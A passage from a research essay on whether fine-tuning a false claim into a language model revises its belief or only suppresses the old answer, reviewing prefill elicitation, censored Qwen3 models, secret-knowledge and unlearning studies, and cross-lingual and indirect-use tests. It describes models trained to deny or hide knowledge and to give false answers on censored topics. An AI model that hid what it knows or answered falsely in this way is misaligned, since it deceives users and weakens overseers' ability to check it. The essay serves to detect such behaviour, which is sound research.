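The two fine-tuned models give identical results after the neutral opening, but differ after the opening that leans towards 350°F and with the plain document. Switching from one leaning opening to the other shifts the original model's log-odds by 3.46, so some shift is expected even without fine-tuning. The thoroughly changed model shifts by a similar 3.17. The shallow model shifts by 5.94, so its answer depends on the opening much more than it did before training.

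Fine-tuning still changed the shallow model's log-odds after the opening that leans towards 350°F, from −5.25 to −2.08. This weakened the model's preference for 350°F there without reversing it, so a tester who only counted reverted answers would miss the change.

### Models that were known to hold the answer

To interpret a failure to revert, a tester needs to know how often the method works when the model definitely has the information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model answered as if it knew the user's gender, another followed encoded instructions, and a third gave hints about a secret word it never stated. Separate tasks confirmed that all three could use what they had learned. Another language model then tried to guess each secret from the trained model's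 output.

Prefilled continuations let the guesser succeed more than 90 per cent of the time for the gender and the encoded instructions, although a random guess about gender would be right half the time. They worked much less well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the English word, and the success rate improved when they asked for it in another language. A cake model could likewise have a low probability for "350" after every opening and still produce "177°C". Cywiński and colleagues also chose their openings on a separate validation set. A tester should do the same, because someone who tries hundreds of openings on the cake claim and reports the best one will probably find a reversion whatever the model has retained.

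### The censored Qwen3 models

Models with a planted secret may be easier to test than models that learned to state falsehoods during ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse questions on politically sensitive subjects or answer them falsely. The researchers mostly used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

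The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, used 10 to adjust their methods and tested on the other 90. To establish the correct answers, they sampled 20 responses to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, and extracted individual factual claims. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the censored models' responses. It scored each response from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and recorded which facts the response mentioned or contradicted.

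The main evidence that the models retained the facts is that they sometimes stated them without any help. For 68.8 per cent of the facts, Qwen3-32B gave more correct statements than contradictions across ten ordinary responses to each question, and for 22.2 per cent it gave more contradictions. The corresponding figures for the smaller model were 26.5 and 43.8 per cent, so its ordinary responses are weaker evidence that it retained the facts.

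Casademunt and colleagues then tried several ways of getting more accurate answers. The prefilled answers restated the question as the start of a sentence and added no information, so they resemble the neutral opening in the cake example. The table gives the average score and the percentage of responses that contradicted at least one fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: score | Qwen3-32B: responses with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: score | Qwen3-VL-8B: responses with a falsehood |
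|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Prefilled answer | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Continuation outside the chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Sixteen example answers | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| General honesty training | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Placing sixteen truthful answers to unrelated questions before the test question worked best on Qwen3-32B. Answers to random chat questions also helped considerably, so filling the context with earlier conversation probably accounted for much of the improvement. General honesty training, which used examples of a model admitting to deception on unrelated subjects, worked best on the smaller model. The share of facts that this model stated correctly more often than it contradicted, across ten responses, rose from 26.5 to 73.2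 per cent. The training data did not cover the censored subjects, so it could not have taught the model these facts.

The training may have changed something other than honesty, though. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also raised accuracy, while fine-tuning on the same questions with answers from DeepSeek, a model from another Chinese developer, left accuracy close to its starting level. The ordinary examples may have partly undone the censorship or moved the model towards the views of the system that wrote them.

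Prefilling slightly increased falsehoods in the smaller model, from 45.4 to 48.3 per cent. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about three points, so the increase may be due to chance. Refusals also fell, from 17.6 to 9.0 per cent, which left more answers that could be false. If the percentages count all responses, the share of falsehoods among non-refusals fell slightly, from about 55 to 53 per cent. Prefilling did not make this model reliably truthful. The model was poorly suited to this test, because it kept producing a reasoning trace even when the researchers tried to switch reasoning off.

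Continuing text outside the chat format and providing example answers both had larger effects on three bigger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528's score, for instance, rose from 15.3 to 82.6 with the first method and to 76.9 with the second. But no method eliminated falsehoods from any of the models. The remaining falsehoods could come from suppressed facts that the methods failed to elicit, facts that the model never learned, or ordinary mistakes. A comparison with GPT-4.1-mini can't distinguish these causes, because a different model's answers don't show how Qwen3 would have answered before its censorship training.

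### Can the models recognise their own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could identify their own false answers. They showed each model one of its earlier responses as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on truthful and untruthful responses, was 86.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 83.2 per cent for the smaller model. GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8 and 96.3 per cent respectively on the same responses. Truth probes scored 71.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B, worse than the model's own judgements, and 82.7 per cent for the smaller model, about the same as its own judgements.

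Accuracy was lower when the researchers asked the models directly, in the same conversation, whether their last response had been inaccurate or biased. It fell to 75.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 34.4 per cent for the smaller model. The smaller model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because it answered yes after 51.6 per cent of its truthful responses but only 20.5 per cent of its untruthful ones.

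The models judged supposedly external answers well, which suggests that they could use the suppressed information when judging, even though they hadn't used it when answering. This is stronger evidence for suppression than the continuations alone, since no one supplied an opening. However, a model could classify many censored answers correctly by their style, because they often sound like official statements and the question asked about bias and evasion as well as accuracy. This would be harder with a cake model's statement that cakes bake at 450°F, which has no such style. *Self-Correction Bench* also found a difference between judging another's answer and one's own for ordinary errors, so the difference is not specific to censorship.

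### What else can bring back the original answer

An opening can supply the answer the tester is looking for. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) directly edited facts in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then placed extra text before the question. In one example, they changed a model's answer about the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, but the old answer returned when the extra text included a question about whether Biden was president. When the extra text was a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article, one version of Llama 3 8B gave the old answer in 72.5 per cent of cases, although the edit had worked every time without the added text.

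Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases in which an edited model had already reverted, so those rates don't measure how often edits fail in general. The added text also named or described the old answer, so a model with no memory of it could have copied it from there. In the cake test, the tester should avoid naming either temperature and add an opening that leans towards a third one, such as 400°F. If the model follows that opening just as readily, its answers show how easily an opening leads it and are little evidence that a stored answer has returned.

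An opening can also change whose words the model is producing. The continuations outside the chat format that worked so well on the Qwen3 models presented the answer as coming from a different, unbiased system. The resulting text sometimes also included falsehoods, framed as what a censored system would claim. Similarly, a cake model that continues an ordinary recipe may write 350°F because most recipes do, even if it has fully accepted 450°F. Asking in the opening for the correct temperature rather than the usual one is more informative.

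A prefilled opening may also lead the model to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that standard training and evaluation reward models for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. An opening that stops just before a number makes guessing more likely, because almost any fluent continuation is a number. Casademunt and colleagues' transcripts contain several apparent guesses. In one forced continuation, Qwen3-32B gave the name of Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo's wife, Liu Xia, as "Xiao Bingwen". The same passage correctly described her harassment, so it mixed retained information with invention.

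Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original shows how the original already responded to each opening, but not whether 350°F is a memory or a good guess. Testing that requires a model that never knew the fact. The tester could make one by training the same original model to state a baking temperature for an invented dish. The original had no earlier answer for that dish, so if the openings also pull the new model's output towards 350°F, that temperature is its usual guess about ovens.

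### Openings that the model does not accept

A model may also detect that it didn't write the opening. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this with simple choices, such as between independent and blockbuster video games. They kept only questions on which a model chose the same option in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for either the option the model had chosen or the other one into the model's answer, its reasoning or an earlier turn.

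When the inserted text was reasoning for the option Claude Opus 4.5 did not prefer, the model moved away from that option 48.6 per cent of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. In all eight models tested, the odds of returning to the usual answer were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it supported it. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

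These were preferences, and most models like the cake model are smaller open-weight models, so the percentages don't carry over. But the design is useful because it tests openings in both directions. If the cake model returns to 450°F after an opening that favours 350°F, the tester should check whether it also abandons openings that favour 450°F. If it abandons both, it is probably reacting to the insertion itself. Following an opening doesn't prove that the model accepts it either. When Wang and colleagues inserted the first words of the visible answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the words as foreign but still followed their direction in 28 per cent of cases.

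### What a reversion means

The cake model has very probably retained its original answer if it gives 350°F after openings that neither mention that temperature nor change the speaker, and does so much more often than the model that never learned it. This is evidence against complete replacement, but it doesn't distinguish suppression from an in-between state, because in both cases the model can give 450°F after some openings and 350°F after others. The two differ in which temperature the model relies on in other tasks, which a test of continuations can't detect.

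If the model still answers 450°F after every opening, belief revision becomes more likely, but a model that is pretending would give the same answer as long as no opening ended the role. Challenging the model may reveal more, since Sutradhar and Roger found that models under repeated push-back gave up claims supplied in the prompt more easily than claims trained in with synthetic documents. Suppression also remains possible, because the secret-word models held information that most prefilled openings failed to bring out. The test measures how easily the original answer can still be elicited, so a low score may mean that the answer is gone or that the tester hasn't found an opening that brings it out.

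## Rephrased questions, other formats and other languages

A tester can also change the question rather than write the start of the answer. Suppose the cake model was trained only on English questions asking for the standard baking temperature. If training changed only that assertion, the model should still give 350°F when the question is rephrased, set as multiple choice or asked in Turkish. If training revised the belief, all of these answers should change. Both predictions can fail, because ordinary knowledge often doesn't carry over from one form of a question to another, and suppression sometimes does.

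### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how much of the change reaches a form of the question that training did not use. It uses L, the log-odds of 450°F against 350°F from the prefill test. For an untrained form f:

T(f) = [L(f) after − L(f) before] ÷ [L(trained form) after − L(trained form) before]

A ratio of 1 means the untrained form changed as much as the trained one, and 0 means the untrained form did not change. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Each cell under "before" and "after" shows the probabilities of 450°F and 350°F, followed by L.

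| Form of the question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change in L | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained form | 0.01 and 0.90; −4.50 | 0.90 and 0.05; 2.89 | 7.39 | (1) |
| Paraphrase | 0.02 and 0.90; −3.81 | 0.85 and 0.08; 2.36 | 6.17 | 0.83 |
| Multiple choice | 0.02 and 0.95; −3.86 | 0.35 and 0.60; −0.54 | 3.32 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.30 and 0.40; −0.29 | 0.45 and 0.35; 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

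After fine-tuning, the model favours 450°F in Turkish but still favours 350°F in the multiple-choice form, even though its preference shifted about six times as much in the multiple-choice form. It started with a strong preference for 350°F there, so even a large shift did not reverse it. In Turkish it had almost no preference before fine-tuning, so a small shift was enough. Someone who looked only at the final answers would wrongly conclude that training had changed the model's preference in Turkish but not in multiple choice.

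The Turkish question would normally use Celsius, so it changes the unit as well as the language. A tester should also ask in English about 232°C and 177°C to find out which change matters.

### Models already answer differently by language

The weak starting preference in the Turkish row is realistic. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on which country a city, artist, politician, landmark or festival belongs to. Its benchmark of 10,000 facts consists of about 800 questions, each in 13 languages, and each language is paired with one country, such as Thai with Thailand. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4 per cent of the time when the question was in the correct country's language and 9.9 per cent of the time in the other languages. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the error rates were 4.6 and 25.8 per cent.

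Some of this gap may come from guessing. A model that answers "Saudi Arabia" whenever an Arabic question contains an unfamiliar name will be right about Saudi artists in Arabic but not in English, even if it knows nothing about them. The cake model could similarly give whatever temperature is most common in Turkish recipes.

The format can distort the starting point even more. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata, made four false versions of each, and asked models to label all of them true or false in eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 67 to 76 per cent of the false statements in English, depending on how the researchers had made them, but only 25 to 30 per cent in Korean. It also accepted more of the true statements in Korean (88 per cent against 80), so it was mostly answering "true" more often. Such a model would probably answer "true"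 to a Korean true-or-false question about 450°F even if nobody had implanted the claim. The tester would also need to ask about 350°F, and to put both questions to the original model.

Comparing before with after corrects for these different starting points, but new information may also spread poorly between languages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this by training models from scratch on two languages at once. They added 2,048 facts about invented entities, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination, so the researchers could estimate how much each appearance contributed to correct answers. Their score works much like the transfer ratio:

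score = 100 × (gain in accuracy per appearance in the other language) ÷ (gain per appearance in the language of the question)

A 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic scored 0.9 per cent, averaged over both directions. Training on a fact about 110 times in one language therefore helped as much as training on it once in the other. The score was 1.9 per cent for English and Russian, and 5.9 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model.

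To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, with each copy using its own set. The score was −2.6 per cent, which they interpret as no sharing, since noise can push the estimate slightly below zero. Differences in grammar, culture or text quality could not explain this result. When the two copies shared half of the numbers that represent each token, the score rose to 82.7 per cent.

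These models are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and had far less training, so a tester should not expect a transfer ratio of 0.01 from the cake model. But facts these models learned in one language barely transferred to another, even though nobody had suppressed anything in them. A low ratio in Turkish could therefore also come from poor transfer between languages rather than suppression.

The invented dish from the prefill test can serve as a control for this. We can train the original model on a temperature for that dish, using the same method and a similar number of examples, to see how far a claim spreads when there is no existing belief to displace. Log-odds between two temperatures can be used to measure this claim too. If the Turkish ratio for the invented dish is also about 0.07, the cake model's low ratio is not evidence for or against suppression.

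### What happens when training removes a fact in one language

Unlearning is fine-tuning intended to remove a fact from a model. It is a useful comparison because it often leaves the fact in place and only stops the model from stating it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, June 2026) reports how far this effect spreads between languages.

The researchers used TOFU, a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and translated it from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They first taught a model about all the authors in one language. Then they chose two of the authors (1 per cent) and trained the model, in one of the five languages, to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers about them. They then asked about those two authors in all five languages. They repeated this unlearning step with five different selections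 of authors. A separate language model checked whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, which gave a score out of 100.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers asked the questions in the language in which the model had learned the facts.

| Language of teaching and questions | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
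|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in the language of teaching removed nearly all the correct answers. Unlearning in another language ranged from more than half as effective (English on facts taught in Turkish) to ineffective (any other language on facts taught in Chinese). Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over best between languages that share both a script and a family, as English and German do, and that sharing either one also helps. They found similar patterns in Gemma2-9B and with two other unlearning methods. They also cite Lu and Koehn (2025), who found similar transfer between languages when editing a model's weights directly.

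They add that unlearning transfers more strongly from the languages with more pretraining text, English and Chinese. The table supports this for English but less clearly for Chinese, because unlearning in Chinese affected facts taught in German less than unlearning in Russian or Turkish did.

Transfer was often strong even from a language in which the model could barely answer. Before unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 in English. Unlearning in English lowered its English score by 10 points and its Turkish score by 55. The transfer ratio from these raw scores would be 5.5, which is not a meaningful measure of how far the change spread, because the English score could not fall by more than 11 points. The log-odds of a correct answer have no such floor, but they also give unstable ratios when the trained form has hardly changed.

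Xiang and colleagues explain the low English score with a further experiment, on models that had learned the facts but not yet unlearned them. The model taught in English scored 11 when it answered German questions in German. Telling it to answer them in English raised the score by 61 points. The gain was 27 to 30 points for questions in the other three languages. The model must therefore have been able to retrieve the stored facts from German questions, and much of the difficulty lay in expressing the answers in German. Pairs of languages with larger gains also tended to show stronger transfer of unlearning (a correlation of 0.50).

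The same instruction would help with the cake model. The model might answer a Turkish question with 177°C when it replies in Turkish, but with 450°F when told to reply in English. In that case, the language of the answer matters more than the language of the question. A Turkish question could already elicit the trained claim, and the low transfer ratio came partly from how the tester asked for the answer.

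### How reversible the unlearning was

Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning. The activations remained very similar in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones, where the model turns its internal representation into words. This suggested that the facts were still in the model. The researchers acknowledge that similar activations don't prove that the model still retrieves the same fact, so they also tried to restore the answers.

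They trained a second model to unlearn a different group of authors, and recorded how its activations on English questions about that group differed from those of the model before unlearning. This gave them a direction for each layer, which they subtracted from the first unlearned model's activations while it answered questions about the authors it had been trained to forget. This recovered about half of the lost performance on the English questions in Qwen and about 90 per cent in Gemma. Directions calculated from English also restored some answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese. Random directions of the same size helped much less.

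The direction came from questions about other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing answers. Qwen must still have stored at least half of what it appeared to have forgotten, and Gemma must still have stored most. Both figures are upper estimates of what this method recovers in practice, because the researchers adjusted its strength on the same questions they used to measure recovery.

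This was a favourable case for finding suppression, because training a model to output "I don't know" gives it no new answer to replace the old one, unlike training a cake model to output 450°F. The experiment also covered only simple facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may behave differently.

Still, a high transfer ratio does not rule out suppression. Unlearning in English blocked more than half of the Turkish answers, and much of the unlearning could be undone without teaching the facts again, so suppression can reach forms of the question that training never used. A high ratio does not rule out pretence either, since a model can keep playing a role in any language.

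### How implanted claims fare in other formats and languages

For a claim that competes with an old answer, the most direct evidence comes from an earlier study of synthetic document fine-tuning. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, implanted claims about cake baking, gravity and recent events, mostly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested each claim in four formats:

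- A multiple-choice question with four options, one of them the implanted answer. The true answer is not always among the others.
- A multiple-choice question that includes both the implanted and the true answer.
- An open-ended question, with another model judging which version the response fits better.
- A description of both versions, followed by a request to reason about which is more likely to be true.

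The fine-tuned models mostly favoured the implanted claim in the first three formats. They did so less often in the fourth, and the drop was larger for less plausible claims. A Haiku model, like the gravity model of Slocum and colleagues, used the inverse cube law in a physics problem but rejected it when shown both versions of the law.

Unlike the others, the fourth format supplies the true version and gives the model room to reason. If the model rejects the new law in this format, the old answer could have survived and been brought back by the description. The model could also have accepted the new law and then found the true version more convincing. If the original answer returned in response to an English paraphrase that named neither law, that would be better evidence that it had survived.

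The ranking of the formats can also change. When Wang and colleagues described the truth in detail in the system prompt, the model's answers to the two-version multiple-choice questions switched to the truth, while its answers in the open-ended and reasoning formats changed much less. No single format therefore gives the model's real answer.

Their results also show why the original model needs the same tests. For events after its knowledge cutoff, it sometimes chose the false version, probably because the researchers had picked surprising real events and the false versions seemed more likely. On open-ended questions about events before and after the cutoff, the original models declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned ones about a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores, so some of the difference between the scores before and after fine-tuning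 could come from which questions the models answered.

Translating all the tests into several other languages gave roughly the same results as in English. The claims transferred much better than Gaber and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Haiku already connected the words for cake and gravity across languages, whereas the small models first had to learn what Cultramive was. Training on 40,000 varied documents may also spread a claim further than training on questions and answers. The similarity across languages is evidence against a block that depends on English wording. But the average over languages and claims could hide a single language in which the old answer survived, so the transfer ratio for the cake claim should be calculated separately for each language.

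### Facts that can be recalled in only one direction

Reversing a question is another way to change its form. Someone could ask the cake model which common food has a standard oven temperature of 450°F. If it answers "pizza", it seems not to have accepted that cakes bake at 450°F.

The training objective offers a simpler explanation. When "cake" comes before "450" in the training text, training raises the probability of "450" given "cake", but it need not raise the probability of "cake" given "450". Language models often fail in this way with true facts too, and researchers call this the reversal curse. The reversed question is also harder in itself, because a cake has one standard baking temperature but many foods bake at 450°F.

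The model probably learned the old answer in both directions, because pretraining text contains both "bake the cake at 350°F" and "at 350°F, the cake needs half an hour". Fine-tuning on one order may leave the other untouched, and the model may then name cake when asked what bakes at 350°F. This shows that part of the old association has survived, but not that anything is suppressing it. A model that had fully accepted 450°F would give the same answer if it had never been trained on the reversed question. Synthetic documents that mention the temperature and the cake in both orders should reduce the problem, and a control fact trained with the same ordering would show how much of it remains.

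### Interpreting partial transfer

The control fact is the baseline for these comparisons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the claim about the invented dish has transfer ratios of 0.85 for a paraphrase, 0.90 for multiple choice and 0.08 for Turkish. The cake claim had 0.83, 0.45 and 0.07. Its paraphrase and Turkish ratios are therefore about what we would expect for any newly learned fact. Only the multiple-choice result needs a separate explanation, because the cake claim transferred half as well there as the control claim, which had no old answer to displace.

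Ordinary failures of generalisation should increase with the distance between the trained and untrained forms, whatever the claim. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the shift in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations weakened gradually as questions moved further in meaning from those conversations, though it still affected a separate task on gender bias. Such a decline is compatible with all the readings, so it is weak evidence about the old answer.

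Suppression becomes more likely when the ratio is close to 0 in forms where the control transfers well. The model's log-odds there should be close to their original value, so that it prefers 350°F about as strongly as before. A model that has become unsure would prefer it less strongly. Which forms get the new answer should also depend on some feature of the training examples, such as their wording or answer format, because the block would have learned to respond to that feature. If the cake model gives 450°F to every question phrased like its training examples and 350°F with its old confidence to everything else, suppression explains the pattern well.

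An in-between state should produce a more varied pattern that is just as stable. The cake model might give 450°F to open-ended questions in English, German and Turkish, and 350°F to multiple-choice questions in all three. Distance from the training examples would not explain this, because an open-ended Turkish question is further from them than an English multiple-choice question. A tester who searches through many forms might find a pattern by chance, so they could work out the rule from half of the questions and check whether it predicts the answers to the other half.

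Suppression is still possible even if the prediction succeeds, because the multiple-choice questions name 350°F, and seeing that answer could undo the suppression in every language. Adding both temperatures to the open-ended questions would help distinguish suppression from an in-between state. If the answers then change to 350°F, naming the old answer probably caused the change. If they stay at 450°F, the model's answer depends on the format itself, and an in-between state becomes more likely.

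## Indirect use, scrutiny and challenge

The tests described so far mostly ask the cake model about baking temperatures. A task that doesn't mention them shows whether the model relies on 450°F to work out something else. The tendency to rely on a claim in this way is the model's inference disposition, and the tendency to state the claim when asked is its assertion disposition. Assertion-level fine-tuning rewards only the assertion, so if the model also writes 450°F into an oven's control code, the change has spread beyond what training rewarded. Indirect use is the most direct test of an inference disposition because the tester observes the reliance instead of inferring it from activations or from answers to questions about the claim.

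A model can affirm a false fact when asked directly without reliably using it in indirect tasks. Slocum and colleagues compared models trained on many kinds of synthetic document about a false fact with models trained only on paraphrases of one description of it. Both did about equally well on direct questions, but the models trained on paraphrases used the fact much less in indirect tasks.

An indirect task is informative only if the original model used 350°F in it. The task should also be new to the fine-tuned model. Synthetic documents describe the consequences of a claim, so an answer about bakery safety might repeat a training document without inferring anything from the temperature. A tester can prevent this by removing documents on that subject before training.

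### Three kinds of indirect task

Slocum and colleagues used three tests of generality, meaning how widely a model applies an implanted fact:

- Downstream tasks ask for a piece of work in which the fact matters, such as the oven code or a web page with a sample recipe.
- Causal implications ask about a direct consequence of the fact, such as the bakery's safety rules.
- Fermi estimates ask for a rough calculation of a quantity that would be different if the fact were true, such as the bakery's maintenance budget.

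Models consistently used a false fact in downstream tasks, unless it was egregious, whether they had learned it through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) or only read it in a system prompt. Both groups also used the facts in the two more indirect tests, whereas mechanistic editing mostly failed in all three. High scores for events after the knowledge cutoff are weak evidence of change, because even the original model often favoured the false version. Since prompting did about as well as SDF, success in these tests is much stronger evidence against suppression than against pretence.

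The results also depend on how vague answers were scored. In downstream tasks, the judge model had to label a response ambiguous unless it showed clear and specific knowledge of one version, and ambiguous responses were left out of the score. In the causal test, a response that never mentioned the false version usually counted as fitting the true one. A vague answer would therefore have no effect on the downstream score but would lower the causal test score.

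The judge also checked for details specific to the false version, which a model can mention without relying on them. This appears to happen in the published transcripts about the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The models were asked to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of university programmes combining psychology and finance. The SDF model cited invented research on traders and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited the invented effect but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the mechanistically edited model, which did not use the claim. The SDF model's estimate was higher because it assumed more students per programme and added $12.7 million in research income, and its answer did not derive either figure from the claim.

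Another task in the transcripts, a request to improve a trading program, nearly stated the claim by mentioning that retail traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. Someone who had never heard of the invented research could have picked up the idea from that remark. The judge had instructions to discount answers that only followed the task's framing, but it would be better to leave the remark out.

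### An estimate that depends on the temperature

A tester can make a Fermi estimate more informative by fixing every quantity except the one under test. Suppose a business bakes only cakes in 20 electric ovens. Each oven runs for 3,000 hours a year in a room at 70°F and loses 10 watts for every degree it is hotter than the room. Electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. These figures are invented. The tester asks how much the business pays each year to replace the lost heat, without mentioning a baking temperature.

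| Step | With 350°F | With 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from room temperature | 280°F | 380°F |
| Heat loss per oven | 2.8 kW | 3.8 kW |
| Yearly loss per oven | 8,400 kWh | 11,400 kWh |
| Yearly cost for 20 ovens | $25,200 | $34,200 |

Because everything else is fixed, the tester can work out from the total which temperature the model used. An answer of $34,200 implies 450°F, even if the model never mentions a temperature. An answer of $29,700 would imply 400°F, which might mean the model is averaging the two temperatures.

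This would not work if the model had to guess the number of hours. About 4,070 hours of use at 350°F would also cost $34,200, so a model relying on the original temperature could produce the total expected from the new one. Specifying that the business bakes only cakes also matters, because a model that still accepts 350°F for cakes might reasonably assume 450°F for bread.

### Do neighbouring beliefs change?

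A revised belief should also change how the model treats other claims that depend on it. A researcher tested this with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and reported the results in a forum post. Each model learned one of three false claims through SDF: the cake claim, the claim that a dwarf planet called MakeMake II was discovered in 2024, or the claim that mathematical results depend on location.

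For each claim, the researcher wrote 20 statements that should become more likely if it were true, 20 negations that should become less likely, and 20 unrelated statements. A truth probe at the middle layer scored them from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores before and after training.

| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Statements that should rise | Statements that should fall |
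|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Variable mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

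In the 3B model, the related statements rose after training on each of the three claims, but the unrelated statements also moved, so some of the change was indiscriminate. In the 8B model, the unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but the related statements moved clearly in the expected direction only for the mathematics claim. Changes in other statements are good evidence of belief revision only when the statements that ought to change do so and the rest do not.

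The contrast may not be purely an effect of size. The 8B model's score for the cake claim reached only 0.47, so the probe still didn't class the claim as true on average, and there was less reason for the scores of its consequences to change. The mathematics claim reached 0.94 in the same model, and the scores of its related statements did change. The dwarf planet claim started at 0.85, which left little room for training to change anything. Some of its related statements also followed only loosely from it. For example, someone could fully accept that astronomers had found a new dwarf planet and still doubt that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

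Training on the false claims also made the probe less able to separate ordinary truths from falsehoods. In the 8B model, the difference between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematical reasoning, with no deliberately false facts, reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject matter can have a similar effect. Small changes in the related statements' scores could partly reflect this general loss of precision. Because the study used probe scores, it does not show whether the models relied on any of the related statements in a task.

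### Ripple effects of edited facts

Researchers who study knowledge editing call these wider changes ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes positive ripple effects, where related facts change along with the edit, from negative ones, where the edit disturbs facts that should have stayed the same. For example, if someone edits an athlete's team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not.

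The standard benchmark, RippleEdits, tests several kinds of related fact. *PropMEND* (2025) explains that some follow logically from the edited relation, some combine the edit with another fact, and some restate it under another name for the subject. It also warns that models can answer correctly just by copying from the edited fact. A question about the oven temperature for a birthday sponge has this weakness because the answer is still 450°F. The electricity estimate avoids it because the model has to calculate a different number from the temperature.

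Edited models often fail these tests. In the original RippleEdits study, methods that change a model's weights carried the edit over to fewer than half of the related facts, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). Supplying the new fact in the prompt worked better, and larger models did better than smaller ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar difficulty in two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. One model answered 33 per cent of the logical questions correctly and the other 50 per cent, but these figures come from only nine and eight successful edits respectively.

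A cake model that gives 450°F when asked but uses 350°F in its estimates is therefore not necessarily suppressing anything. It may have learned the new temperature in a way that doesn't reach its calculations, as often happens with edited facts. The invented dish from the earlier tests can again serve as a control. If a model trained on a temperature for that dish also fails to use it in estimates, the cake model's failure is probably an ordinary failure of generalisation. If the cake model consistently uses 350°F, that is better evidence that the old answer is still in use than if its temperatures are scattered.

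### Challenging the claim directly

Indirect tasks give the model no reason to doubt the claim. Slocum and colleagues therefore also tested robustness, meaning how well the implanted fact withstands scrutiny. They started with open-ended questions about the fact and then applied pressure in three ways:

- A system prompt warned the model, as in the probe experiments, that it had just been fine-tuned on something false.
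- The researchers showed the model a text that agreed with the false fact and asked it to identify what was false.
- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from it.

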